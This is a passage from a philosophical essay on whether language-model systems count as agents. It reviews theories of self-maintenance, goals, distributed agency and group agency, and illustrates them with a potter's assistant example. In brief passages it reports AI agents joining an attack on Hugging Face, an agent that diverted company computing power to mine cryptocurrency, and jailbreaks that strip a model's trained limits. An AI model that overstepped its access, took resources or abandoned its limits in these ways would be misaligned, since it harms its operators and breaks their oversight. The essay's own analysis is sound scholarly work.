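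The comparison with acting has a weakness. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't intend to kill anyone, but she does intend to play Macbeth. If a language model has intentions like hers, the critics who deny that it has intentions are wrong. If it has none, nobody is playing the role, and "role play" is only a useful way to describe the outputs in familiar terms. Shanahan and his colleagues mainly meant the term as such a description. They also warned that calling the behaviour role play offers little reassurance once a system has tools, because a chatbot playing a character who fears for its life could send real emails in that role. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, attributes the pretence to users instead. They make believe that the chatbot's words have meaning, though the words literally have none.

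In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argues that a user is talking to something like a thread, a virtual instance that the conversation holds together even if the computation moves between machines. He rejects the view that the user is talking to the weights or to a process on particular hardware. To avoid first settling whether the instance has a mind, Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if it makes sense to interpret its behaviour in those terms. Researchers can then ask which quasi-desire led to a given act while the larger dispute continues. This does not yet satisfy the standard theory, which requires states that cause the act, because an interpretation can fit behaviour without identifying its cause.

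For the potter's letter, the thread and its stored notes together seem the most plausible candidate, because they contain the supplier's news, the standing instruction and the plan. But if the same tendency appears in every conversation, whatever the instructions, the weights explain it better than any one thread does.

### Where experiments come in

Some of these disagreements would remain even if we knew everything about the machine. An interpretationist and a realist could agree on every prediction and every internal state and still disagree about whether the system believes anything, because they disagree about what belief is. Keshet and Mele could likewise agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether intentional action requires ownership.

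Other claims in the debate are empirical. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* proposes a test that bears directly on interpretationism. If a model acts as though it holds a certain belief, such as that rain is 70 per cent likely, a single number should be enough to reconstruct, with reasonable accuracy, its answers to many questions that depend on the belief. If no such number fits, interpretationists lose their reason for attributing that belief. Dung's conditions can also be tested, since researchers can check whether a system uses the same information for different goals and revises it when the evidence changes.

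Keshet requires that a state be meaningful for the system itself, and it is harder to say what would count as evidence of that. He writes that there is no evidence of a first-person perspective in these models, which implies that there could be some, but he does not say what it would be. Fenoglio avoids the difficulty by denying that any finding could establish commitment. If an experimenter reran the four minutes before 07:04 and showed that the plan controlled the letter, Fenoglio could accept the result and still hold that only people can answer for what the letter said.

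## Arguments from self-maintenance and goals of one's own

Some philosophers and biologists hold that an agent must be the source of its own activity. One version of this view requires the agent to keep itself in existence through what it does, and another requires it to have goals of its own. These writers consider a bacterium the clearest simple case of an agent, although on the standard theory it never starts an action because it has no plans or intentions. They don't count the potter's assistant as an agent, despite the planning sentences in its log.

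The idea goes back at least to Aristotle's *Physics*, which says that natural things, unlike artefacts, have a source of motion and rest in themselves. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, Aristotle says, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. The wood has a tendency of its own, but the bed's shape and purpose come from the carpenter. He adds that containing a source of change is not enough to make something natural. A doctor who cures himself contains the source of the cure, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. A follower of Aristotle could say something similar about a machine that carries its program inside it.

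Aristotle's contrast more or less settles the question about machines in advance. Modern accounts try to explain what gives organisms an inner source of purpose, which leaves open whether a machine could have one too.

### Three conditions for a minimal agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complained that roboticists and AI researchers defined agents with words that needed explaining just as much. One 1995 definition was that agents "initiate" an ongoing interaction with their environment, with no explanation of what initiating is. Barandiaran and his colleagues started instead with the rough idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they drew three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

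The first is individuality, which means that the system must set its own boundary with its surroundings. An observer can group a desk, a lamp and a pen as "the workplace", but only the observer's interests make them a unit. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough for the reactions to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise from this case, defining an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

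They defend the condition with a regress argument. If a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one, then the observer must be an individual too, which would require a second observer, and so on. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognise it, while a living thing's identity is its own. The regress shows that something must be an individual without an observer, but not that every agent must be. It would stop at the first living observer, and a robot whose identity depends on observers might still act.

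A robot vacuum that returns to its charger has a small self-maintaining loop, in which the battery drives the wheels that take it to the charger, and the charger refills the battery. But the loop covers only energy. The vacuum does not make or repair its own wheels, and it would stay intact in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery, whereas a bacterium falls apart if its chemistry stops for good. A conversational system does even less for itself, since engineers produce its weights and technicians replace its broken computers. The potter's assistant at least writes notes that shape its later runs, but those notes would remain on disk even if it never ran again.

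The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be a source of activity in its exchange with the environment, not merely to be affected by it. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers with tiny movements of its wings. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but it would be hard to use these to distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, since gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second.

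They settled on modulation, which means changing the conditions under which the system and its surroundings affect each other. In their notation, S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

In the first two lines, the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions that shape this mutual influence, and p for those that the system can alter. In the third line, the system's own state changes p during some period T. The asymmetry is that the environment has no matching line. For the diver, p includes the solid ground underfoot. The diver removes that condition with a few muscle movements and then falls under gravity.

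A bacterium modulates its surroundings' effect on it by changing how its flagella rotate, which moves it towards sugar. The vacuum also meets this condition fairly well, because turning away from a wall changes what it will encounter next. A chatbot's reply may change what the user writes, but the chatbot cannot follow a user who leaves. The assistant's letter to the engineer is more like the diver's step, because a few seconds of output alter what may arrive in the mailbox for weeks. The timer does not disqualify the assistant, since the condition requires modulation only at certain times.

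Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the system as a whole do the modulating. A component that follows a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the system is in effect an outside constraint on it. A robot vacuum that heads for its charger whenever the battery falls below 15 per cent probably fails this requirement. The comparison with a single fixed rule is less convincing for a language model, because anything in the input can in principle affect the next token.

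The third condition is normativity. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's own body, but she is not doing it, because it does not serve or answer to any norm of hers. A norm is something a system can fail to meet, unlike the law of gravity, which a planet cannot fail to follow. The norm must also be the system's own. A bacterium's chemistry, for example, makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. Meeting a norm is not enough for agency, because something else may be doing the acting, as when a cat warms her kitten and the warmth is good for the kitten.

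A dirty floor is bad for the vacuum's owner but makes no difference to the vacuum. A flat battery is more plausibly bad for the machine itself, but only if the machine has an existence of its own to lose, which the discussion of the first condition gave reason to doubt. Giving a wrong answer does not change a chatbot. Similarly, the assistant loses nothing if the engineer never replies to the letter, although the potter's kiln stays cold.

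The potter could change this by letting the assistant sell mugs online and pay for its own computing from the proceeds, on the understanding that it stops running when the money runs out. Its actions would then help to keep it running. Barandiaran and colleagues cannot reject this assistant merely because it is not alive, since they say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that networks of habits or patterns of brain activity might also qualify. They could object that the assistant sustains very little of itself, since people still supply the chips, the weights and the electricity, but bacteria also depend on a great deal that they did not make. The definition sets no threshold for how much of itself a system must sustain, so whether the assistant qualifies is much less clear than whether a bacterium does.

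### The verdict on ChatGPT

Fifteen years later, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency* and concluded that it fails individuality and normativity and only partly meets interactional asymmetry. ChatGPT does not produce or maintain itself, and they found it hard even to say which thing the system is, because the hardware runs the same way whatever it processes. Nothing threatens the system if it performs badly. Engineers set its standard of success by choosing the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

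They also pointed out that models could often find mistakes in their own answers when asked, but did not notice them otherwise. They took this as a sign that a mistake is not a failure for the model itself. This evidence has weakened because developers have since trained models to check and correct their work as they go. A defender of the verdict can reply that this checking also serves a standard the developers chose.

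On asymmetry, they compared a model's output to something rolling downhill after the prompt has pushed it. Chance may affect the path, but the model doesn't steer by norms of its own. They conceded that tools, planning and stored notes let a system partly reshape the slope. In their view, these additions improve asymmetry but not individuality or normativity. By this reasoning, the potter's assistant is more active than a chatbot but no closer to meeting the other two conditions.

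They compare the bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard clearly acts, even when his notes mislead him, which suggests that memory is not the real obstacle to agency. If he is an agent and a model with a file of notes is not, the difference must lie elsewhere, presumably in his living body and the habits that make him who he is.

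Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They distinguish operations, whose purpose outsiders define, from actions, whose purpose belongs to whoever performs them. If the potter writes to a supplier, she acts, but if the assistant writes the letter, it carries out an operation. They think people and language models can produce new forms of agency together, but that this does not make the model an autonomous agent.

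Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that their verdict depends on an embodied theory of mind. On the rival computational theory, thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, such as concluding from a rain forecast that one should take an umbrella. Language models can do this, and they grant that on such a theory it is hard to deny that these models are agents. A supporter of that theory will ask what self-maintenance has to do with action. The best answer is that without self-maintenance, nothing seems to explain how an outcome could be a success or failure for the system itself rather than for its users.

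People sometimes act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they think a human self also includes a mesh of habits and commitments that a person maintains by acting on them. One of their examples is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper because she sees herself as a philosopher. On this account, a hunger striker may be preserving the self that matters most to her. But if a pattern of commitments can count as a self, the stable character that training gives a model might count as one too. Human habits, however, tend to fade when people stop acting on them, whereas a model with fixed weights keeps its character whether or not it runs, so its activity does nothing to sustain that character.

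### What is up to the system

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders once defined an agent, roughly, as a system that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it. They accepted that this definition counts both a person and an earthquake as agents. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause", and prefers the philosopher Helen Steward's narrower notion of agents as beings that things can be up to.

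Steward holds that an agent settles what happens, and that nothing it does by exercising its agency had to happen. A hungry animal must eat before long, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how to take hold of the food. Steward argues that this power to act or refrain could not exist if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything in advance, because nothing would be left to settle. Many philosophers say the same about human free will. Steward extends the argument to much of the animal kingdom and, unusually, uses it to reject determinism, since animals evidently do settle things.

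Van Lier finds the argument convincing but notes that it is not conclusive empirical proof, and so adopts a weaker test, under which it makes sense to call a system an agent if things appear to be up to it. Van Lier then asks whether a language model can choose not to respond. Mechanically it can, because the first token the software picks may be the one that ends the text, which leaves an empty reply. But this does not show that the model refrained in Steward's sense, because Chisholm's dilemma about chance and determinism applies to silence as much as to speech. Steward faces the same dilemma about animals and answers that the whole animal settles what happens. Like agent causation, this answer gives an experimenter little to look for in a machine.

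A test based on appearances is also easy to pass. Van Lier describes the autonomy of agents with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability", meaning that someone who knows an agent's character can predict roughly what it will do but never exactly. Van Lier admits that a language model that draws on probabilities and random numbers arguably fits this description already. It is less clear whether the pattern in its behaviour belongs to the model or to the people it learned to imitate.

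Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) gave a fuller account a year later in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They set aside determinism and asked how an agent's situation limits what can be up to it. Three factors matter: what the agent has learned and can still draw on, the range of things it can do, and its environment. The agent's actions change these factors, which in turn affect what it does next. Its behaviour is its own, or "authentic" in their terms, because it can be traced back to the agent's experience.

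Barandiaran and colleagues treat the bacterium as a model agent, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are agents. In their view, such an organism reacts to light as it does because of the kind of organism it is, not because of anything it has learned as an individual. Both sides think agency depends on a system's activity coming from itself, but Barandiaran and colleagues focus on how the system maintains itself, while Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil focus on how it becomes a distinct individual.

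Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require an agent to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack all sorts of objects. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that planned and ran chemistry experiments, does not meet this standard because it had four fixed modules, such as a web searcher and a program for controlling laboratory equipment, and started afresh after each experiment. The characters in the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party come closer, because those who accepted an invitation formed new plans for the day and later remembered what had happened. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil see a case for calling these characters genuine agents inside the simulation, but doubt that the design would work as well in the open world, since the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong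 memory or invented events.

They proposed combining the two designs to give a system lasting memories of its own and the ability to learn or write new tools. Some assistants now keep notes between sessions and write small programs for their own use. If two potters used the same assistant for a year, it might handle the same supplier's letter differently for each because its two sets of notes differed. It is hard to say whether that is enough to make two individuals, partly because either potter could delete the notes in a second.

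Dung would assess agency along five dimensions rather than look for a threshold: goal-directedness, autonomy, and the abilities to affect the world, plan ahead and act for reasons. The potter's assistant could then rank above a chatbot on several dimensions without anyone declaring it an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think we still need a line, because we rely on tools but trust agents, and we should keep fail-safes around anything that only resembles an agent. This is a good reason for people to draw a line somewhere, but a weaker reason to think the systems themselves differ sharply.

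### The refusal test

An article in Social Europe in September 2026 defined agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposed testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Can machines replace human workers?*, makes a similar argument about labour. He divides work into an operational part, carrying out specified steps, and an agentic part, which involves judgement and adaptation. He argues that machines can take over only the operational part, and that factories usually removed judgement from a job before they mechanised it. In his view, AI only simulates agency, because a real agent could refuse and resist as workers can.

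Plenty of people carry out absurd or harmful orders and are still considered agents. The *Social Europe* article replies that agency depends on being able to refuse, even if one doesn't. It argues that someone who obeys a bad order has to overcome her own judgement, her values or at least some discomfort, whereas an AI system has nothing to overcome because it has no ends that an order could conflict with.

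A ticket barrier also refuses passengers, so a test based on refusal must count only refusals that come from the system's own values. But to apply that test, we must already know which values are the system's own, which is what the test was meant to reveal. Chatbots decline many requests because companies have trained them to, and a critic will attribute those refusals to the company. But a conscientious objector may refuse to fight because his parents raised him as a Quaker, and we don't usually attribute his refusal to his parents.

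The article discusses the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a few of the agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. It treats the refusals as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. That is a reasonable suspicion, but inconsistency alone does not establish it, since people with similar upbringings also differ over whether to obey. Varying the task would be more informative. If refusals became more common as the likely harm increased and stayed steady when only the wording changed, they would look much less like statistical variation. They might still express the developer's values, though, so it would remain unclear whether those values were the agents' own.

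Some systems also appear to pursue aims that nobody gave them. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* discusses a preprint in which Alibaba researchers reported that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company computing power to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero describes such behaviour as acting as though the system had goals of its own. If nobody asked for the mining, it counts against the view that AI systems only ever follow goals defined by humans. But an aim that no human gave a system is not necessarily the system's own, just as a muscle cramp that nobody intends does not express what the person wants.

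*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes much further and claims that agentic AI systems can represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. In one sense this is easy to accept. If the engineer has no spare part, the assistant may stop trying to get one and start pricing new kilns. But it does so to keep the workshop running, which the potter asked for. To originate a goal in the demanding sense, it would have to form an aim that serves no earlier one, and it isn't obvious that people do this often.

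### Inherited goals

People's wants for food and company come from evolution, and many of their other wants come from parents, schools and friends. If goals that come from outside can never become one's own, then people have no goals of their own and are not agents. If such goals can become one's own, then anyone who denies this of machines must explain why training cannot have the same effect. Sebo's warning against holding machines to a stricter standard than people applies here. The argument shows that getting its goals from its makers is not enough to disqualify a machine, but it does not show that machines meet the standard.

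Barandiaran and colleagues accept that received goals can become one's own. They note that social norms begin outside a person, but that she adopts them, acts on them, and is affected by whether she succeeds. A girl whose parents taught her to be punctual may later be annoyed with herself for arriving late, even if nobody else notices. They could say that a chatbot has not adopted its norms in this way because failure does not affect it. During training, however, errors do change the model, because the procedure adjusts its weights in response to them. These corrections come from outside, but so do the first corrections a child receives from her parents. Later failures can go on changing the child after her parents stop correcting her, while a model with fixed weights seems to have no way to keep changing like this after training.

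Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give training even less weight as an objection. They say every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, either a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. Agency, for them, depends on whether the individual develops further goals from its own experience. On their view, current systems fall short because developers still prescribe what the systems should learn and how, but training as such does not rule out agency.

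A critic might answer that training is more like brainwashing than upbringing, since a company chooses a model's values deliberately and in detail. Mele gives a well-known example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work. Beth valued other things until her dean had her brainwashed overnight into having values like Ann's. Most people feel that Beth's new values are not her own in the way Ann's are, and Mele explains that the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to assess and control her values. An untrained network has no such capacity to bypass, so its first training is closer to a child's upbringing in this respect. Later retraining that replaces an established character looks more like what happened to Beth.

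Even so, when Beth stays in her office until midnight, she is the one working. The brainwashing casts doubt on her autonomy and perhaps on whether she deserves praise, but not on whether she acts. Similarly, an obedient clerk can start many actions that serve aims he never chose. Such cases are a serious problem for the own-goals criterion, which treats a condition for autonomy as a condition for agency.

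A system may also hold its given goals too weakly for them to count as its own. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating AI agents built on language models as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. One problem they list is jailbreaking, in which someone words a request so that the model abandons the limits its developers trained into it. A goal that a stranger can remove with one paragraph is hard to see as the system's own. Con artists do something similar to people, though, so the difference is one of degree, and researchers can measure how much pressure a goal withstands.

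Butlin makes the most direct case that training can produce agency, drawing on reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system learns to give a better output for each input separately. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it learns to produce outputs whose consequences bring more reward over a whole episode. Butlin argues that such systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Dung objects to a stronger claim, about acting for reasons.

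A robot vacuum rewarded for the area it has cleaned by the end of the day might learn to recharge mid-morning, with its battery still half full, because this lets it finish the far bedroom before noon. The engineers chose the reward, but the vacuum learned the detour by trial and error. The first stage of a language model's training is closer to supervised learning, since the next token in the training text is the same whatever the model predicts. An AI agent trained on whole tasks is closer to Butlin's case, because its search at one step determines what it reads at the next. By his standard, two systems that behave alike may differ in agency because of how they learned.

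Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the reward is still the engineers' norm. Hunger tracks something the animal needs, while a reward for clean floors tracks what the owner wants. But a sheepdog gathers sheep because farmers bred its ancestors for the work and a shepherd trained it, often with rewards. The gathering serves the shepherd, yet nobody doubts that the dog is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues can say that the dog was an agent before anyone trained it, because it was already a living thing with needs of its own. The dog would then differ from the vacuum in having those needs, not in where its goal came from, since both goals came from outside.

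## Theories that spread action over people, machines and networks

The discussion so far has assumed that a single candidate, such as the potter, the model or the conversation thread, started the letter to the engineer. Theories of distributed agency drop that assumption. On these theories, an action can belong to a combination of people and machines, and there may be no single member that started it.

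### Latour's actors

The French sociologist Bruno Latour, in *Reassembling the Social*, complained that people had come to use "social" as if it described a material, like "wooden" or "steely". He preferred to trace the connections among everything that takes part in a situation, without first separating people from things. This approach became famous as actor-network theory. The glossary of the Finnish arts series Nivel quotes a definition of an actor as any thing that "does modify a state of affairs by making a difference".

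Applying the definition means comparing what happens with the thing and without it. Driving in a nail with a hammer is different from doing it without one, so the hammer is an actor. It doesn't follow that the hammer wants the nail in the wall or could put it there alone, and Latour claimed neither. By the same comparison, many actors were involved in sending the letter at 07:04, including the timer, the supplier's message, the engineer's web page and the broken kiln. Latour wanted researchers to list such actors before deciding who was in charge.

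In *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, Latour (2024) illustrates this order of inquiry with cotton. People at a laboratory bench first notice that a material absorbs water, without yet knowing its properties. Later they speak of "hydrophilic cotton", a substance with this power as an attribute. The first is a performance, from which one learns what the thing is by what it does, and the second is a competence, from which one predicts what the thing will do. With AI systems, the competence often comes first. A company sells a program as an agent that takes initiative, and customers interpret its behaviour accordingly. A follower of Latour would start with the log of what the program did and credit it with initiative only if the record justified it.

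But a hammer, a timer and a language model all make a difference, and so does the oxygen in the workshop, because the potter could not have given her instruction without it. Finding out what started the letter requires some way to tell them apart.

### Rammert's levels

In *Where the action is*, the Berlin sociologist Werner Rammert (2008) agreed with Latour that action is not reserved for humans but thought Latour's concept of agency was too flat. He proposed five levels of agency for technical objects, based on how they perform rather than what they are for. A train's brakes can illustrate all five.

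| Level | Description | Other examples | The brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Something outside moves it completely | Hammer | A simple mechanical tool |
| Semi-active | One aspect of it runs by itself | Record player | A small motor works it |
| Re-active | It has feedback loops | Adaptive heating | A measuring instrument feeds back to it |
| Pro-active | Its programs activate themselves | Car stabilisation | It monitors conditions inside and outside the train and starts braking by itself |
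| Co-operative | Its parts are distributed and coordinate themselves | Mobile robots | The brakes at different wheels communicate |

Rammert thought a mechanical description was enough for the first two levels, and perhaps the third. The language of action becomes useful when parts can behave in more than one fixed way, when interaction changes what they do, and when some of them look for new information to select their behaviour. By this standard, the potter's timer is a mechanism, but her assistant is at least pro-active.

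A pro-active system may still do very little that a philosopher would call initiating action. The train's brake starts itself based on its calculations, but its designers may have decided in advance exactly when it will do so. In that case, only the trigger is inside the system, and everything else about the act comes from the designers.

Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer also developed a scale that covers both people and machines. Its lowest level is causality, which only requires having effects. At this level, a bank clerk and a cash machine do not differ, because both hand over money. The next level is contingency, the capacity to act differently, which ranges from selecting among preset options to generating new actions. The highest level is intentionality, which applies when people use words such as "belief" and "intention" to control or interpret what something does.

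People do not always act at the highest level. A clerk who counts out five banknotes from habit may be acting at a lower level than a machine that checks the customer's identity and credit limit and varies the mix of notes. Rammert estimates that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions. That figure must depend heavily on what counts as one activity, but much of what people do is plainly routine.

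Contingency is the useful level for the letter because it concerns how a system selects its act. The timer had no options, while the assistant could have left the potter a note instead. Rammert's scale therefore distinguishes the assistant from the timer, which Latour's definition does not. The scale helps less with intentionality. Rammert says that a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but that engineers can build it as if it did, and he studies when people talk about it that way. A realist about mental states would say that this describes how we talk and leaves open whether the program has intentions.

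Rammert adds that people cannot tell from a single movement what kind of act it was. Suppose someone's eye twitches, a stranger winks back, and the first person winks and laughs. The twitch now counts as the start of a flirtation. If both had looked away in embarrassment, it would have counted as a nervous tic. Similarly, the letter becomes an enquiry from the potter's workshop if the engineer answers it and she takes up the correspondence, but a malfunction if she apologises for a computer error. This explains well how people settle what an event was, but the potter's response at breakfast cannot change what caused the letter at 07:04.

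### Who flies the Airbus?

Rammert then asks who flies two hundred tourists to Tenerife, and concludes that the unit that acts is the whole mixture of people, machines and programs, which he calls a hybrid constellation. The pilot knows the destination, can intervene and answers for the flight, but depends on a co-pilot and on controllers on the ground. The airline chose the route and the departure time, and would not have sent the plane without enough paying passengers. An engineer might mention the engines and the rudder, and above all the autopilot, which corrects height, speed and direction for most of the journey. The automatic landing system sometimes even limits the pilot's ability to intervene. Rammert reserves this answer for advanced technologies whose parts work closely together, so it does not apply to a man with a hammer.

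Rammert also explains why we still name a single actor. We credit Descartes with the thought "I think, therefore I am", although he drew on other thinkers, printers distributed the sentence and generations of professors taught it. According to Rammert, writing the sentence down interrupted a continuous chain of acts, and we emphasise that act and disregard the others. He thinks textbooks treat the actor as a kind of God who creates from nothing, when people act in the middle of things already under way.

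This directly challenges Chisholm's prime mover, but it does not show that the choice of link is arbitrary. If Descartes had written a different sentence, the printers would have printed that one, whereas a different printer would still have printed the same sentence. The text people read depended on Descartes in a way that it did not depend on any printer, which is a reason to call him its author.

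The flight is also less puzzling if we separate the different things each party contributes. A controller's clearance may trigger the take-off. The airline chose Tenerife over other destinations, and the goals came from its owners' wish for profit and the passengers' wish for a holiday. The autopilot guides the plane for most of the way, while the pilot stands ready to take over, much like the driver of Frankfurt's coasting car.

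Whether anyone can find an initiator also depends on how the parts are organised. Rammert contrasts hierarchy, in which fixed rules link specialised parts in a set order, with what he calls framed interactivity, in which loosely connected units adapt to one another within a common frame. One of his models for framed interactivity comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of a team navigating a warship into San Diego harbour after the ship's navigation system had failed. The team members divided up the measuring, plotting and correcting without a plan for doing so. One can trace an order in a hierarchy back to whoever gave it, but there may be no such order in a team like this one. In 2008, Rammert thought that engineers rarely built technology this way but might start to.

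More recently, Rammert's *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology* has extended the approach to self-driving cars, video surveillance and systems of many software agents. The publisher describes the book as a "post-ANT" programme, meaning one that comes after actor-network theory. It examines how autonomy and control are both "distributed and attributed". The earlier essay already treated naming a single actor as something people do afterwards, so this is more a development than a change of mind. But the wording usefully separates how control is shared from whom people credit with it. An airline could hand more of the flying to software while passengers still credited the pilot.

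### Groups with judgements of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have defended the more demanding idea of a group agent. Unlike a hybrid constellation, a group agent must believe and want things as a whole. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that any intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. He argues that some firms, courts and states meet these conditions. A crowd of pedestrians does not, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

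List's main argument is that social scientists need group agents in their explanations. Economists explain a firm's behavior by its pursuit of profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War as a contest between two strategic states. If a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to believe that the thing really has it. Unlike an interpretationist, List treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency. In his view, something is an agent because it meets the three conditions.

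Sceptics who treat "the firm intends" as shorthand for what its managers intend oversimplify, as an example in List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) shows. In the example, which comes from legal scholars, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
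|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons well. If the court counts votes only on the last question, it finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If it counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds him liable, even though most judges think he is not. If it takes a majority vote on all three questions, it contradicts itself, because it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

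Two majorities of two among three judges must have at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 judge in common. Here they have exactly one, and only that judge accepts the conclusion. With three premises, there need not be anyone who belongs to all three majorities. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every employee opposes the sacrifice even though each premise has a majority. If the group follows the majority on each premise, it will make the sacrifice anyway.

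List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. Their proof covers procedures that accept any rational combination of individual views, treat all members equally, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee collective judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule its members on a particular proposition. Its judgements still depend entirely on theirs, but members' votes on a proposition do not always settle the group's judgement on it.

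The example assumes that the judges vote sincerely. If Judge 1 cared only about the verdict, she could vote against the contract as well, and the defendant would win under either procedure. The more members vote this way, the more the group's judgement follows their wishes about the outcome, and the less need there is to credit the group with a judgement of its own.

### What a network of programs would need

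List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on "social" hardware. A group's beliefs and goals depend on committees and voting rules instead of circuits. If he is right, there is no obvious reason why a group agent's members could not be programs.

Suppose the potter's workshop uses three advisory programs and a fourth that places orders. The fourth buys a new kiln if most of the advisers report that the old one is beyond repair and most report that the workshop can afford a replacement. If the advisers split as the judges did, two of the three recommend against buying, but the fourth program still places the order. None of the advisers selected this act alone. But a spreadsheet formula could combine their outputs in the same way, so a verdict that differs from most members' verdicts is not enough to make the network an agent.

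To meet List's conditions, the network as a whole would need a picture of the workshop, such as a shared record that all the programs rely on. It would also need aims of its own, and the picture and aims together would have to produce its actions. For example, the network might cancel the order once a spare part turned up, because the record had changed and the aim was to have a working kiln. It would also have to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must then decide in September whether to cut other spending. A network whose programs start afresh each morning would need some way to make earlier decisions bind later ones.

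Finally, attributing beliefs and desires to the network should explain something that describing the separate programs does not. A thousand copies of a chatbot answering a thousand strangers would fail this test, as pedestrians do, because describing each one separately would explain just as much.

List points out that a firm cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system may run with no human taking part. People make up the firm, but they usually only cause the machine to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist. He infers that AI systems could become more independent of people than firms are. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think that such differences make corporations the wrong model for the moral responsibility of AI. A firm can perhaps respond to moral criticism only because the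 people in it can, and a network of programs has no such people. List answers that what matters is whether the whole can respond to reasons, however it does so, but he does not claim that present systems can.

### Acting without a body

Another objection is that groups have no bodies and so must rely on others to act for them. In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich answers with the case of Jim, who wants to break a shed window. Jim controls a ball-shooting machine through a device that reads signals from his brain. He sits still, the machine fires and the window breaks. Jim seems to have broken the window, just as he would have by throwing a stone.

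The argument assumes that every action has an agent and that every agent has mental states of some kind. Himmelreich thinks most theories of action share these assumptions. If breaking the window was an action, its agent must have been Jim, because the machine has no mental states. An agent can therefore act without moving its biological body.

Himmelreich distinguishes three ways of acting without the usual bodily movement. In a proxy action, someone else performs the act, as when a spokesperson delivers a president's statement. In an extended action, the agent performs the act but a tool does the moving, as in Jim's case. In an extended movement, the thing that moves counts as part of the agent's body, as a well-fitted artificial arm might. Group actions are proxy actions, so the objection about bodies no longer applies, but a group would still need a mind to be an agent.

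The same assumptions count against spreading action too widely. Latour counts the ball-shooting machine as an actor, but for Himmelreich it cannot even be a partner in a joint action, because each partner needs mental states. This makes the letter awkward to explain, since if the assistant has no mental states, either someone else was the agent who sent it or nobody performed an action at all. The potter is the natural choice, with the assistant as her proxy. But unlike Jim, who wanted that particular window broken, the potter had never heard of the engineer. Her general instruction may have been enough, as it might be if an employee had written the letter, but an employee has a mind of her own and could be the agent too.

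### Intentions formed along with the model

In all these cases, somebody or something already has an intention and others help carry it out. Barandiaran and Almendros use the term "midtended agency" for an arrangement in which the intention itself forms between a person and a language model.

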